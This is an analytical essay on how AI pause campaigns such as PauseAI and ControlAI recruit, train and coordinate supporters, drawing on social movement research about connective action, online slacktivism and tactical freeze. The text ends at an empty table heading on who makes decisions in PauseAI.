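After six months, the group whose trainees will train others looks the same as the group whose trainees won't. Each has eighteen organizers and new local groups that trainees have started. By the end of the second year, the first group has four times as many organizers as the second, which is about to shrink as its original trainers leave.

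This arithmetic simplifies the real process. New organizers probably need more than half a year before they can teach well, and each generation may learn a slightly worse version of the method. The fastest case also requires the group to find and train nearly 240 people in two years. But the arithmetic does show that the numbers to ask for are how many trainees stay and how many of those train someone else.

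### PauseAI's recursive organising

PauseAI has a plan of this kind, which it calls recursive organising. Da Rui and Fournes describe it as organizers training the next organizers, so that capacity multiplies instead of depending on central hiring. A chapter leader should teach the people around them to do the work, then help the best of them become leaders too. Da Rui and Fournes believe that many people are already worried about AI, and that growth is limited by how many of them the organization can take in and develop.

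To support the plan, they cite Han's finding that groups become stronger by developing their members, and the example of Ella Baker, who they say built parts of the civil rights movement this way. Baker, an experienced organizer, helped students found the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee in 1960. The committee sent young organizers to live in Southern towns and bring forward local leaders, and it later did much of the work of Freedom Summer.

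Both precedents are relevant, but neither shows that PauseAI can multiply its organizers quickly. Han did not count how many generations of organizers the chapters she studied produced. The committee's organizers often spent months or years in one place, earning the trust of people who had good reason to be afraid. PauseAI, whose best-known training lasts a weekend, hopes to reach a critical mass within two or three years.

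That training is PauseCon, a conference for volunteers. *PauseCon London '26* (Jonathan@PauseAI, 2026) says the conference aims to send organizers home with the skills and confidence to build local groups and run campaigns. The first took place in London in June 2025. *One year of PauseAI UK* puts attendance at around 60 volunteers, but the event's registration page, PauseAI UK's *PauseCon London 2025*, lists 96 people as having gone. The 96 may include speakers or people who came for only part of the program.

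The second PauseCon, in Brussels in February 2026, brought together around eighty people from fifteen countries for workshops on campaign strategy, communications and community organizing. The third, in London from 5 to 7 September 2026, included a canvassing session where people could practice what they had learned. PauseAI's *PauseCon London 2026* lists 107 attendees, though the earlier mismatch is a reason to treat this as a maximum. The conference ended the day before Jacob Coxon's public accusation, so dozens of newly trained PauseAI volunteers were on their way home just as the surge began.

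PauseAI US, the separate American organization, runs its own PauseCon. *PauseCon US* advertised four days in Washington in April 2026, with lobbying training and meetings at congressional offices. PauseAI US also recruits local group leaders by application, and it asked for volunteers who already knew about AI governance and could give five to ten hours a week. Taking applications fills posts quickly, but it selects people who are already confident enough to apply, whereas the Obama campaign's organizers looked for leaders among the volunteers they had met.

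#### What people did after the trainings

PauseAI reports a good deal of activity by people who attended its conferences. After the first one, in London, its German group organized a statement that about 150 professors signed, and a volunteer, Didier Coeurnelle, proposed and funded the conference in Brussels. Within weeks of the Brussels conference, according to da Rui and Fournes, attendees had founded PauseAI Belgium, held the largest AI safety events in Czechia that year, and begun working with volunteer lawyers to explore suing governments for negligence over AI risk. The German group also gained another full-time organizer.

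One volunteer, a software developer, told their story in the comments on the essay. They watched a recorded talk from the first PauseCon in January 2026, joined PauseAI's online community, and traveled to Brussels in February. There, for the first time, they met people in person who shared their worry. They then quit their job, and had been volunteering full time since March. This is what McAdam would lead us to expect, since the volunteer had been concerned about AI for months but quit only after meeting others.

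These are real achievements for an organization with so little money, and founding a national group takes more initiative than attending a march. The training's contribution is harder to judge. PauseCon is free, but people have to apply, and the organizers look for those willing and able to give their time. Some attendees would have started something anyway. PauseAI also names the projects that succeeded but does not say how many of the eighty people at Brussels did nothing further. We would need that number to decide between the first two columns of the table.

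The third column depends on whether attendees went on to train others. Da Rui and Fournes say they did, writing that leaders from the early chapters trained "the second and third generations of volunteers", who would go on to found other national chapters "or were already running" them. Those who were already running a chapter did not become leaders through the training. The essay gives no example of one person training a second, who then trained a third. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an attendee's account, comes a little closer. Local organizers described tactics such as recruiting at festivals and following up repeatedly with representatives, and other attendees planned to copy them. If they carried out the plan, that would be volunteers learning from each other.

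#### How a German local group starts

The most detailed account of PauseAI's method describes its local groups in Germany. A possible leader emerges from among the volunteers or through contact with existing AI safety and effective altruism groups. A full-time volunteer who looks after local groups plans a first event with the local people, then travels to their city to help them hand out flyers and advertise online. After the event, the new group joins a monthly call with the other groups, and the national chapter starts tracking its results. The chapter suggests topics and activities for meetings, but groups often try their own ideas, and the chapter repeats the successful ones elsewhere. It also tries to keep a group going if its leader leaves.

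Much of this resembles the method Han and McKenna describe. The new leader does real work beside someone experienced and has other leaders to talk to every month. The plan for a leader's departure is sensible too, because da Rui and Fournes admit that early groups sometimes ended when one or two volunteers got busy or moved away.

But the process is not yet recursive, at least as they describe it. The same full-time volunteer travels to each new city, so the number of groups can grow only as fast as that person can travel or the chapter can find more people like them. It would become recursive if, say, the leader in Leipzig went to Dresden to start the next group. The British groups may face a similar limit. *One year of PauseAI UK* lists three main activities for them: delivering a standard talk, lobbying local politicians, and helping people get to protests. Someone could do all three well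 for years without learning to develop another leader.

#### What the published totals can tell us

If trainees were regularly training others, growth in the number of groups should eventually accelerate, but the totals for national groups do not show this. Before the Brussels conference, PauseAI's newsletter *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* announced new groups in Canada, Serbia, Romania and India, and gave a total of 15. In mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes counted "more than fifteen". They also wrote that PauseAI had not yet built an organized presence in Asia, so the Indian group either did not last or was too small to count. Either way, the number of announced groups is a poor measure of how many leaders PauseAI has.

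Growth within countries looks better. PauseAI France launched ten local groups between December 2025 and the middle of 2026. If each has a leader who was not leading before, the chapter gained ten new leaders in about half a year. The essay does not cover who trained them or whether any of them has trained anyone since.

Protest attendance has grown faster still. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that it doubled roughly every seven months, almost exactly the doubling time for organizers in the first column of the table. But crowds can also grow because of news coverage or alliances with other groups, so this isn't evidence that recursive organizing works. Pull the Plug, for example, supplied about half of the people represented at the February 2026 march. PauseAI UK expects progress in AI to be the main cause of its growth, and sees its own job as making good use of existing concern.

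PauseAI had no way to count participation until 2026, when it ran its first campaign with a new emailing tool, so its earlier records could not have settled the matter. It has since begun setting up a database of contacts. Outsiders have not supplied the missing data. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) surveyed the field in late November, but most of the groups had written their own entries and nobody had independently verified them.

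It is also still early. On the illustration's timetable, people trained in Brussels in February 2026 would spend six months becoming organizers and the next six training others, so a second generation would appear around February 2027. For people who attended the September conference in London, the second generation would appear in autumn 2027.

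## How digital networks do without organizations

PauseAI needs at least about a year to train organizers who can then train others, but people with phones can respond to a news story the same afternoon. Several scholars regard digital networks as a form of organization themselves, because the networks do much of the coordinating that a union or membership group used to do. If these scholars are right, a campaign could grow very large with few trained leaders.

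### The free-rider problem

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why people who share an interest often fail to act on it. If campaigners win a treaty on AI, everyone benefits, including people who stayed at home, and one extra marcher will almost never decide the outcome. A self-interested person will therefore leave the work to others, which economists call free riding.

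We can write Olson's argument as a condition. A person takes part only if

p × B + s > c

where B is what the person gains if the campaign succeeds, p is the chance that their own participation makes the difference, s is any benefit they get only by taking part, and c is what taking part costs them. In a campaign of many thousands, p is close to zero. Participation then depends on whether s is greater than c, however much people want the campaign to win.

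Trade unions gave their members insurance and legal help that other workers couldn't get, which raised the personal benefit of joining (s). Campaign groups hired buses and told people where to meet, which reduced the effort and expense of taking part (c).

Some people take part anyway. Someone who cares about everyone alive may think that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction is worth giving up a weekend. But a campaign that wants millions of supporters can't rely on finding that many people who think this way.

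### Connective action

The political communication scholars W. Lance Bennett and Alexandra Segerberg proposed another solution in *The Logic of Connective Action* (2012). Connective action is collective action that people coordinate through personal sharing on digital networks, with little or no role for formal organizations. Cao (2016), reviewing their later book of the same name, notes how closely its title resembles Olson's.

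To mobilize people without organizations, a digital network needs easy ways to share things and a theme that people can make their own, which Bennett and Segerberg call a personal action frame. Their best-known example is "We are the 99 percent", from the Occupy Wall Street protests of 2011. People posted photographs of themselves holding handwritten accounts of their debts, medical bills or lost jobs. Anyone with such a story could join by telling it, without first accepting a political program. A slogan calling for the end of capitalism would have stopped spreading when it reached people who were not anticapitalists.

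In Olson's terms, c is close to zero because posting takes almost no effort. The benefit s comes from the act itself, since people like to say what they think and to have friends respond. They will take part even if they know their own post won't change the result. Posting also helps recruit others, because friends see the post and may add their own.

Bennett and Segerberg distinguish three types of network by how much organizations do in them:

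- In an organizationally brokered network, organizations agree on the demand and use digital tools mainly to manage their supporters.
- In an organizationally enabled network, organizations provide a website and a broad theme, then let participants supply their own reasons. Put People First, a coalition of more than 160 British groups, did this before the G20 summit of 2009. About 35,000 people joined its march in London.
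- In a self-organizing network, people coordinate through social media and other platforms with little help from organizations. The Spanish *indignados*, who occupied city squares in May 2011, kept parties and unions at a distance.

AI campaigns include all three types. PauseAI's network is mostly brokered, because its central team sets the demand and the messaging. Pull the Plug's December march was closer to the enabled type, because it had separate blocs. The self-organizing type is visible on social media, where scattered complaints about AI were turning into organized campaigns by June, according to IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026).

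PauseAI has chosen a single demand over a broad theme. Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement "needs one clear, defensible demand", and a reply to a reader under their essay cites Occupy as an example of people who shared their dissent but had no clear request. A politician who sees a PauseAI crowd knows what it wants, but having a single demand probably loses PauseAI some supporters. An illustrator who is angry about copyright can join a march against AI companies without changing her mind about anything, but she has to accept an argument about superintelligence before PauseAI's demand makes sense to her.

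For some purposes, people sharing their views is most of what a campaign needs. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) asks readers to tell friends and colleagues about their concerns and keep posting their views online. He argues that people judge which opinions are reasonable by listening to those they trust, and that AI professionals are too few to show what ordinary people think. If the aim is to make worry about AI seem normal, thousands of people talking about it have already achieved part of that aim.

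Organizations did more than get people to take part. A union has officers who can negotiate with an employer, and members who will usually honor the agreement. It also pays lawyers, keeps records, trains newcomers and goes on meeting after reporters have left. Bennett and Segerberg reply that networks can do more of this than critics assume. The protest camps of 2011 ran kitchens, libraries and daily assemblies, and online platforms stored and passed on information that an office would once have handled. Their reply is good on logistics and information but weaker on negotiation, because a government that wants a deal needs someone to negotiate with.

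### When anyone can start a campaign

Bennett and Segerberg's argument is mostly about people who join campaigns. *Digitally Enabled Social Change* (2011), Jennifer Earl and Katrina Kimport's study of online petitions, boycotts and letter-writing campaigns, shows that reducing the money and effort needed for protest also affects who can start a campaign. They found that the web greatly reduces both and lets people act together without being in the same place.

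A group that uses the web only to advertise a march gets a bigger or cheaper version of what it did before. Earl and Kimport think the change is deeper when campaigners make full use of the web's low costs and of people's ability to act together without meeting. One person can then run a campaign that would once have needed an office, a budget and staff, so an established organization is no longer necessary.

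On 10 September 2026, a week after the Sanders–Casar bill was announced, two Americans each wrote a letter for others to sign, without needing a mailing list or anyone's permission. They used Resistbot, a service that delivers letters to American officials and lets people sign by text message. Courtney wrote an open letter to the Senate, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, after reading about the warnings from Anthropic researchers that day. Michael wrote *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The numbers of signatures were small: Courtney's letter had 645 after eight days, and Michael's had 271 after six.

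Earl and Kimport also question the assumption that a movement has to last. A sudden rush of participation might have its effect quickly, as a flash flood does. In January 2012, for example, Wikipedia shut its English site for a day to protest two American copyright bills, and Google collected more than seven million signatures against them. Congressional leaders postponed both bills that week.

Large organizations took part in that protest, so the network did not act alone. The protest's goal was also unusually well suited to a brief campaign, because opponents of a bill may need to win only once. A treaty on AI would require governments to negotiate, pay for inspections and resist pressure from industry for years. A sudden rush of emails might help defeat a law that weakened AI regulation, but it is harder to see how it could keep a pause in force.

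### Groups that learn from their mailing lists

David Karpf, who defended mobilizing in his response to Han, argues in *The MoveOn Effect* (2012) that the internet has produced a different kind of organization rather than letting campaigners do without organizations. MoveOn began in 1998 as a petition asking Congress to censure President Clinton and move on to other business. By the time of Karpf's book, a few dozen staff ran campaigns for a list of about five million people. MoveOn counted everyone on the list as a member, whether or not they paid or had ever met another member.

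Members of such a group rarely vote on what it does, but Karpf thinks they still influence it. His *Analytic Activism* (2016) describes how staff send different versions of an email to random samples of the list, see which gets more responses, and send that version to everyone else. They can test issues the same way, and drop a campaign that few members care about. A traditional association might have learned which issues its members cared about only from a survey or from those who came to meetings.

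Karpf names two limits on the method. The first, which he calls the analytics floor, is that small lists can't produce reliable tests. Suppose 3% of recipients usually act on an email, and a better subject line would raise this to 3.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance, a group would have to send each version to about 20,000 people. ControlAI has more than 200,000 people on its mailing list, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum. It could therefore run this test, but a local PauseAI group with eighty addresses could not.

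The other limit is the analytics frontier, the point beyond which what matters is hard to measure. Staff can count clicks by the evening, but they may need a year to learn whether a volunteer has become a good leader. A group that relies on the faster numbers will tend to choose easy requests. It could become very good at mobilizing people without noticing that it had stopped developing its volunteers.

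### How little most participants do

By the early 2010s, critics had begun to call low-effort online participation "slacktivism", but Science News' *Online causes may attract more clicks than commitments* reports that the debate rested on anecdotes. *The Structure of Online Activism* (Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich, 2014) instead used complete records from the Save Darfur Cause, a Facebook group against the mass killing in western Sudan. Members could donate and invite their friends, and almost 1.2 million people had joined by January 2010.

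Lewis and colleagues examined the 1,085,463 people who had been members for at least 300 days, so that everyone had had enough time to act. Of these, 99.76% had never donated, and nearly 95% of the roughly 2,600 donors gave only once. The whole Cause raised $90,776, or about eight cents per member.

Members were much more willing to recruit than to donate. About 28%, or some 300,000 people, brought in at least one other person. The free-rider condition would predict this, because inviting a friend took almost no effort, while the average donation was $29. Lewis and colleagues suggest that members assumed the million others would pay. The network had therefore solved the free-rider problem for joining the Cause, but not for funding it.

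The most influential 1% of members, together with everyone they recruited directly or through others, accounted for 63% of the Cause's membership and 47% of its money. One person recruited 1,196 members. Even a network without formal leaders may depend on a few people who do far more than everyone else.

The odds of donating were also about seven times as high for members whose recruiter had donated. But people who had joined on their own had odds about 3.6 times as high as those who had been recruited. This can be reconciled with McAdam's finding that personal ties predicted who went to Mississippi, because clicking on a friend's invitation is very different from making a dangerous journey with that friend. The result is mildly encouraging for the pause campaigns, since many of the people who signed up in September 2026 probably did so after reading the news and not because a friend had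 sent a link.

Lewis and colleagues concluded that Facebook had "conjured an illusion of activism". They point out that charities typically get donations from 2% to 8% of the people they write to, and that the Save Darfur campaign raised over $1 million by mail in 2008. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Facebook, because charities choose whom to write to, often earlier donors, while anyone could join the Cause. Lewis and colleagues also acknowledge that the records don't show which members went to a march or wrote to Congress.

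Low average participation isn't always a failure. Governance Across Borders' *Online slacktivism* (2014) compares it to the "1% rule", the observation that most members of online communities contribute nothing. Wikipedia has far more readers than editors and still works, because a few people can write an article that everyone uses. This defense helps pause campaigns less, because they need enough votes to make a politician fear losing a seat, and a few people can't supply them.

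Petitions are similarly unequal. In *Political Turbulence* (2015), Helen Margetts and colleagues used data from government petition sites to study how online campaigns grow. Taha Yasseri, Scott Hale and Margetts later published an analysis of about 20,000 petitions to the British government. More than 99% failed to reach the 10,000 signatures that earned an official response. Only 0.1%, or about twenty petitions, reached the 100,000 needed for Parliament to consider a debate.

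In one model of petition growth, existing signatures bring in new ones at a rate that falls as the petition gets older. The rate fell so quickly that most petitions had little chance of taking off after the first day or two. Margetts and colleagues found that people respond to seeing how many others have signed, which helps popular petitions and hurts unpopular ones. Cheap tools let many more people start campaigns, but nearly all of these campaigns stay small, and it is hard to predict which will grow.

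### Whether small acts lead to larger ones

Defenders of small online acts say these acts can lead to greater involvement. Someone who signs a petition today may come to a meeting next month, so in their view the campaign should care less about how little the first act involved. Psychologists began testing this idea long before the internet.

In 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving in their front yards. Only 17% of those who had been asked for nothing earlier agreed. Others had agreed two weeks before to display a tiny sign on the same subject, and 76% of everyone asked to display the tiny sign later accepted the large one. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who do a small favor for a cause start to see themselves as the kind of person who supports it.

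In a 2013 online study, Yu-Hao Lee and Gary Hsieh similarly found that participants who signed a petition about gun control were more likely to donate to a related charity afterward. This evidence is weaker than that from the yard signs, because participants chose whether to sign, and those who did may have cared more to begin with.

In other experiments, by contrast, Sandy Schumann and Olivier Klein (2015) found that people who had taken an easy online action for a group were less willing to join a discussion or demonstration for it. The participants seemed to feel they had already made a useful contribution.

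Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza (2014) help explain why the results differ. In one of their experiments, they gave passersby a free poppy to honor veterans, either to wear where others could see it or in an envelope, and then asked for a donation. People who got the envelope gave more. Kristofferson and colleagues argue that a public gesture can satisfy the wish to look good, while a private one reminds people of their own values.

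If this carries over to politics, an email to a lawmaker is a better first step than a badge on a social media profile, because few people see the email. In most of these experiments, somebody made the second request, so a campaign that collects signatures and never contacts the signatories can't benefit from their new view of themselves. Most of the experiments measured a second act minutes or weeks after the first, so they can't show whether a petition is a useful step toward years of volunteering.

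### What pause campaigns have asked of people online

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published the first mass statement for a pause, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but no leading company did. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, although the early list included forged names.

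In October 2025 the institute published a much shorter statement, a single sentence calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that companies could do it safely. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who had advised President Obama. They could support the statement without agreeing on much else, as participants in connective action often do.

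Other campaigns send messages directly to politicians. In early 2026, PauseAI introduced Activoice, a tool that lets a supporter send a politician a personalized email in under a minute. Each national group chooses which politicians to target. The French group estimates that its supporters used Activoice to send more than 1,000 emails during a campaign about AI and jobs. ControlAI offers similar tools in the United States and Britain (ControlAI, 2026), and PauseAI US runs its own system for calls and emails.

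| Campaign | Reported volume | Further steps the campaign offers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 pause letter | More than 30,000 signatures | None in the letter |
| 2025 superintelligence statement | More than 100,000 signatures | None in the statement |
| ControlAI's contact tools, to January 2026 | More than 160,000 messages from more than 30,000 people | Local chapters |
| PauseAI's campaign around India's AI summit | Thousands of emails in fourteen countries, and thousands of petition signatures | Volunteering with a national group |
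| PauseAI US's calls and emails | More than 5,000 | Local groups and meetings with lawmakers |
| Courtney's letter on Resistbot | 645 signatures in eight days | Inviting friends to sign |

The number of messages can make a campaign look larger than it is. ControlAI's supporters sent about five messages each on average, and an American who writes to two senators and a representative has already sent three, so the number of people is a better guide to ControlAI's support. In Britain, its subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* About a quarter of the list, or some 50,000 people, was British, so roughly one British subscriber in five had written if each sent a single email, and fewer if some wrote repeatedly. That share is far higher than the share of Save Darfur members who donated, as we would expect, because sending an email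 takes only a minute.

The speed of emailing through Activoice is also a weakness in PauseAI's reasoning. Da Rui and Fournes argue that a mass of emails impresses politicians partly because each writer took the time to find out whom to contact and think about what to say. Activoice saves people most of that time, so an email is weaker evidence of how much its sender cares, and politicians may know this.

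The campaigns do ask people to go further. ControlAI invites Americans who want to do more to join a Citizens Chapter, where they can meet others nearby. Its *How to Help* offers a call with advice to anyone who has contacted more than five public officials, which is a sensible way to find committed people. PauseAI US trains volunteers to visit lawmakers and reports 194 meetings so far. By its figures, that is about one meeting for every 26 calls and emails, but the people who met lawmakers may not be the ones who called or emailed.

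PauseAI UK has linked the small act to a larger one more directly. During a campaign to make AI companies liable for damage their models cause, it asked supporters to write to their member of Parliament and request a meeting. Its email builder found the right member and suggested what to write. In *Possible mistake EAs are making and shout out to AI UK*, one supporter says they had never written to a politician before and found the idea daunting, but that the group made it "shockingly smooth". The tool saved effort on the email that the supporter could then put into preparing for the meeting.

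Invitations like these are easy to send, so they are little evidence of how many people accept them. Around 200 people a month were applying to volunteer with PauseAI by mid-2026, and da Rui and Fournes write that newcomers were arriving faster than the organization as a whole could take them in. Activoice could add people to that queue within a day, but someone still has to call them.

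## Making decisions and changing tactics

A campaign that can reach thousands of supporters in a day still has to decide what to ask them to do. It may later need to ask for something different, once politicians have learned to ignore supporters' emails or police have learned to clear protesters from a square. In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), Tufekci argues that many movements struggled to make such decisions partly because they had formed so quickly over the internet.

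### From fast assembly to tactical freeze

Online tools remove much of the slow work of preparing a protest. A hashtag can bring people into the street for a rally that might once have taken organizers six months to prepare, and volunteers can manage supplies with crowdfunding and a shared spreadsheet. The slow work was dull, but people who did it together learned whom to trust and how to settle arguments. Tufekci calls these gains network internalities. A movement that skipped the work lacks them, and may not notice until it has to choose a new tactic, answer an offer or resolve a dispute.

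She compares the internet to the Sherpas who carry oxygen and fix ropes for inexperienced climbers on Everest. With this help, many people climb higher than they could alone, and they are fine as long as nothing goes wrong. But in a sudden storm, they need skills they would have learned on smaller mountains. A networked movement likewise faces its hardest decisions when it is very large and only a few weeks old.

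Tufekci calls the result tactical freeze. The movement carries out one spectacular action and then repeats it or stops, because nobody can propose a different tactic and expect the others to follow. She also uses the term for a movement's inability to negotiate or to push for particular policies.

Her main contrast is the March on Washington of August 1963. Bayard Rustin and a small staff had about two months to bring some 250,000 people to the capital and home again. They arranged for more than 2,000 buses, worked out how many toilets the crowd would need, and warned marchers not to bring sandwiches with mayonnaise, which would spoil in the heat. They could work this fast because the churches, unions and civil rights groups behind the march already existed, and many of their leaders had known each other for years.

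Those leaders also had to settle a dispute on the day of the march. John Lewis, the young chairman of the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, planned to say that his group could not wholeheartedly support President Kennedy's civil rights bill, and the Catholic archbishop of Washington threatened to withdraw. A. Philip Randolph, who had first planned such a march in 1941, asked Lewis to change the speech for the sake of unity. Randolph could not force him to, but Lewis respected him and agreed.

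In October 2011 Lewis, by then a member of Congress, visited the Occupy camp in Atlanta and offered to speak. The camp's assembly made decisions by consensus. One participant objected, the assembly could not agree, and Lewis left without speaking.

The civil rights movement also changed tactics repeatedly. Between 1955 and 1964, it went from a bus boycott to sit-ins, freedom rides and citywide campaigns. McAdam, whose research Tufekci draws on, found that protest surged after each new tactic and declined as opponents learned to counter it. Occupy Wall Street was less successful at moving on from its first tactic. Police cleared its camp in New York's Zuccotti Park in November 2011, and a month later protesters tried to occupy another site nearby.

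Protesters occupied Istanbul's Gezi Park in 2013 to stop the government from building on it, but they had difficulty negotiating. In mid-June the prime minister met a delegation and offered to wait for a court ruling and then hold a referendum. The delegates could report this offer but had no authority to accept it. Protesters debated it in open forums, and police cleared the park on 15 June.

Tufekci does not call these movements failures, and the plan to build on Gezi Park did not go ahead. She also warns against judging them by the standards of the 1963 March on Washington, which came near the peak of a movement that had been growing for years. The Zuccotti camp was the start of a movement.

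The internet's role is the least certain part of Tufekci's argument. Most of the movements she studied were left-wing and antiauthoritarian, and many of their members rejected leaders on principle. The Atlanta assembly might well have turned Lewis away even without the internet. Tufekci recognizes both causes. She calls the principle "horizontalism" and uses "adhocracy" for the habit of leaving each problem to whoever shows up, which digital tools make easier. But both were present in Gezi and Occupy, so we can't tell from these cases how much each contributed.

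### Leaders whom nobody chose

Rejecting leaders caused similar trouble long before social media. Jo Freeman, a political scientist and feminist, described it in "The Tyranny of Structurelessness", an essay she first gave as a talk in 1970. The women's liberation groups she wrote about avoided formal leaders and rules because they associated both with domination.

Freeman replied that no group stays structureless for long. Some members are friends who talk between meetings, and by the time a meeting starts they have half decided what the group will do, even if they aren't plotting anything. The other members can't vote them out because the friends hold no official position, and a newcomer may never learn how the group really makes its decisions.

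Journalists added to the problem by picking a spokesperson when a group had none, because they needed somebody to quote. Other members then resented her for speaking on their behalf, although they had given her no way to find out what they wanted her to say.

Freeman thought unstructured groups were good for talking. She thought they could also manage a single task if they were small and their members were similar, in constant contact and able to do each other's jobs. For anything bigger, she wanted members to choose people for specific jobs and hold them responsible. She also recommended rotating the jobs and sharing information widely.

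The essay draws on her own experience, not a systematic study, so it does not show how often informal elites take over. Examples are easy to find online, however. Wael Ghonim, a Google employee, anonymously ran the Facebook page that called Egyptians to protest on 25 January 2011. In 2014, one of the activists behind Occupy's best-known Twitter account took sole control of it. Whoever holds the password to a movement's main account has some of a leader's power, and members may find this out only during a dispute.

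### Strategic capacity

A group can have leaders whom everyone knows and still make poor decisions. Marshall Ganz spent sixteen years with the United Farm Workers, a union of mostly Mexican American farm laborers, before he became a sociologist. He wanted to know why it succeeded in California in the 1960s when a rival with much more money did not. His answer, in *Why David Sometimes Wins* (2009), is that its leaders had more strategic capacity, meaning the ability to keep devising good strategy as circumstances change. He divides it into three parts:

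- Motivation is how much the leaders care about solving the problem, which affects how long they will work at it.
- Salient knowledge is what they know about the people, places and institutions involved.
- Learning practices are the habits that let them question what they are doing and combine ideas in new ways.

A leadership team tends to have more of each if its members come from different backgrounds, know people inside and outside the community, and have experience with different tactics. Ganz also favors organizations that hold regular, open meetings with the authority to make decisions, raise money from several sources, and have leaders who must answer to the people they represent.

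He gives an example from a strike against grape growers. Early in 1966 the union's leaders met to plan how to pressure Schenley, a liquor company that owned vineyards. Somebody suggested camping outside its headquarters in New York. Others proposed marching there, but it was too far, so someone suggested its San Francisco office instead, and then someone suggested Sacramento, the state capital, to involve the governor. Cesar Chavez, the union's leader, suggested making the march a pilgrimage, since it would take place during Lent. Nobody had come to the meeting with that plan. The strikers walked roughly 300 miles, and Schenley agreed to recognize the union just before they arrived.

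Ganz took part in the campaign he was praising, and any strategy looks better after it has won. But he also describes how the union later declined as Chavez took more and more control and drove out people who disagreed with him. This left Chavez with more authority than in 1966 but fewer people who would suggest a better idea.

### What long meetings are good for

Francesca Polletta, a sociologist, defends long participatory meetings in *Freedom Is an Endless Meeting* (2002), a history of American movements that tried to practice democracy in their own organizations. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee sometimes debated for days. Polletta argues that these debates were useful as well as principled, because people who had argued about a decision understood the reasons for it and were more willing to take risks to carry it out. Poor Black Southerners with no say in official politics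 learned to run meetings and defend their views, and the organizers heard ideas they would not have had themselves.

Long meetings can therefore produce network internalities. Occupy's assemblies also lasted for hours, and Polletta's history suggests why they did not help more. Participatory groups often depended on friendship, which let members argue fiercely without suspecting each other's motives. Groups that grew quickly often struggled to bring newcomers into those friendships. An assembly in a public square consists mostly of newcomers, and different people may come each night.

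This is a problem for any pause group that wants to become more democratic. A meeting of everyone who signed up in September 2026, held to decide its strategy, would be much more like one of Occupy's meetings than one of the committee's. The group might do better to start with local groups whose members already know each other, and have them send delegates.

### Hong Kong and Spain

Protesters in Hong Kong in 2019 had no formal leaders but kept changing tactics for months. They began by opposing a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. After two enormous marches in June, they surrounded the police headquarters, broke into the legislature, occupied the airport, called a general strike, formed a human chain across the city, and boycotted businesses that backed the government. The government had withdrawn the bill by November, when pro-democracy candidates won control of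 17 of the 18 district councils.

Protesters in Hong Kong in 2019 proposed ideas on LIHKG, a forum where readers vote posts up or down, and ran polls on the messaging app Telegram. They could also respond to mistakes. After some protesters tied up a mainland journalist at the airport in August, others apologized online the next day, and a huge rally that weekend was deliberately peaceful.

Nobody had to obey the polls. People who disliked a plan could stay home or try a different one, and peaceful and militant protesters mostly kept to an understanding not to denounce each other. The movement could therefore change tactics without a joint decision, because many small groups tried things and others copied whatever seemed to work. Tufekci's argument largely doesn't account for this possibility.

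Her argument is stronger on negotiation. By the summer the protesters had five demands, including an inquiry into the police and free elections, and their slogan was "five demands, not one less". No one could have agreed on their behalf to settle for three. It's unclear how much this mattered, because Beijing was unlikely to offer free elections to any negotiator. In June 2020 it imposed a national security law that made open protest extremely dangerous.

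Many of the protesters had taken part in the Umbrella Movement of 2014, which occupied major roads for 79 days and split over what to do next. They concluded from it that they should keep moving. The Civil Human Rights Front, a coalition of civic groups, organized the biggest marches, as it had since the early 2000s. People can evidently bring network internalities from an earlier campaign, even one that failed.

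Spain's *indignados*, whose movement is also known as 15-M after its first protest on 15 May 2011, left the squares after a few weeks. Many then joined neighborhood assemblies or an existing campaign against evictions. In January 2014, academics and left-wing activists founded Podemos, a party that took up many of 15-M's complaints and attracted some of its participants. Podemos won 8% of the vote in the European elections that May and more than 20% in the general election of December 2015, and entered a coalition government in 2020. Ada Colau, the best-known leader of the eviction campaign, became mayor of Barcelona in 2015.

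15-M never decided to create a party, and many participants disliked the idea. Some participants built a new organization that could do what an assembly could not, such as stand for election and negotiate a coalition. As in Hong Kong, they had experience to draw on. The sociologist Cristina Flesher Fominaya argues that 15-M looked spontaneous but grew out of years of activist networks and assemblies.

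Podemos let its members vote online on leaders and important policies. In *The Digital Party* (2019), Paolo Gerbaudo found that members of such parties nearly always approved what the leadership proposed. Someone who votes yes or no at home can't amend the proposal or hear another member's objection to it, so a group may hold frequent votes and still give its members little practice in deciding together.

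This evidence suggests that a movement that assembles online can still change tactics, particularly if its members have campaigned before. Changing tactics also seems to need much less agreement than negotiating. A pause campaign would have to do both, since a treaty would almost certainly involve compromises over which systems to ban and for how long.

### Who decides in PauseAI

PauseAI always had some structure, but in its early years it could be hard to say who was in charge. Volunteers worked in teams, each with a leader, a document listing its responsibilities and a channel on the chat service Discord, where PauseAI did most of its coordination. A leadership group of about twenty people shaped the overall direction. According to da Rui and Fournes, different members turned up to each meeting, and decisions were made across a "sprawling Discord server". In such a system, as Freeman would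 have recognized, the people with the most free time can easily end up with the most influence.

In December 2025, PauseAI replaced this group with a small paid executive, which now consists of a chief executive (Fournes), an organizing director and a communications director. A board that includes the founder, Joep Meindertsma, oversees them. Experienced volunteers can give their views through an advisory council that meets monthly. The executive also moved its decisions into a shared database, which PauseAI says records what was decided, who decided it, when and why. Freeman wanted groups to spread information this way, but the database helps members only if they can read it.

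In March 2026, PauseAI adopted a charter that describes it as a federation, in which local groups and chapters share a mission and message but run their own work (PauseAI, 2026). Chapters use the PauseAI name under a licence that the central organization can revoke. The central organization also plans to take control of the web domains and social media accounts that chapters depend on, but had not finished doing so by mid-2026. Central control would prevent a repeat of what happened to Occupy's Twitter account, but a chapter that fell out with the center would be left with very little.

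| Decision | Who makes it | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
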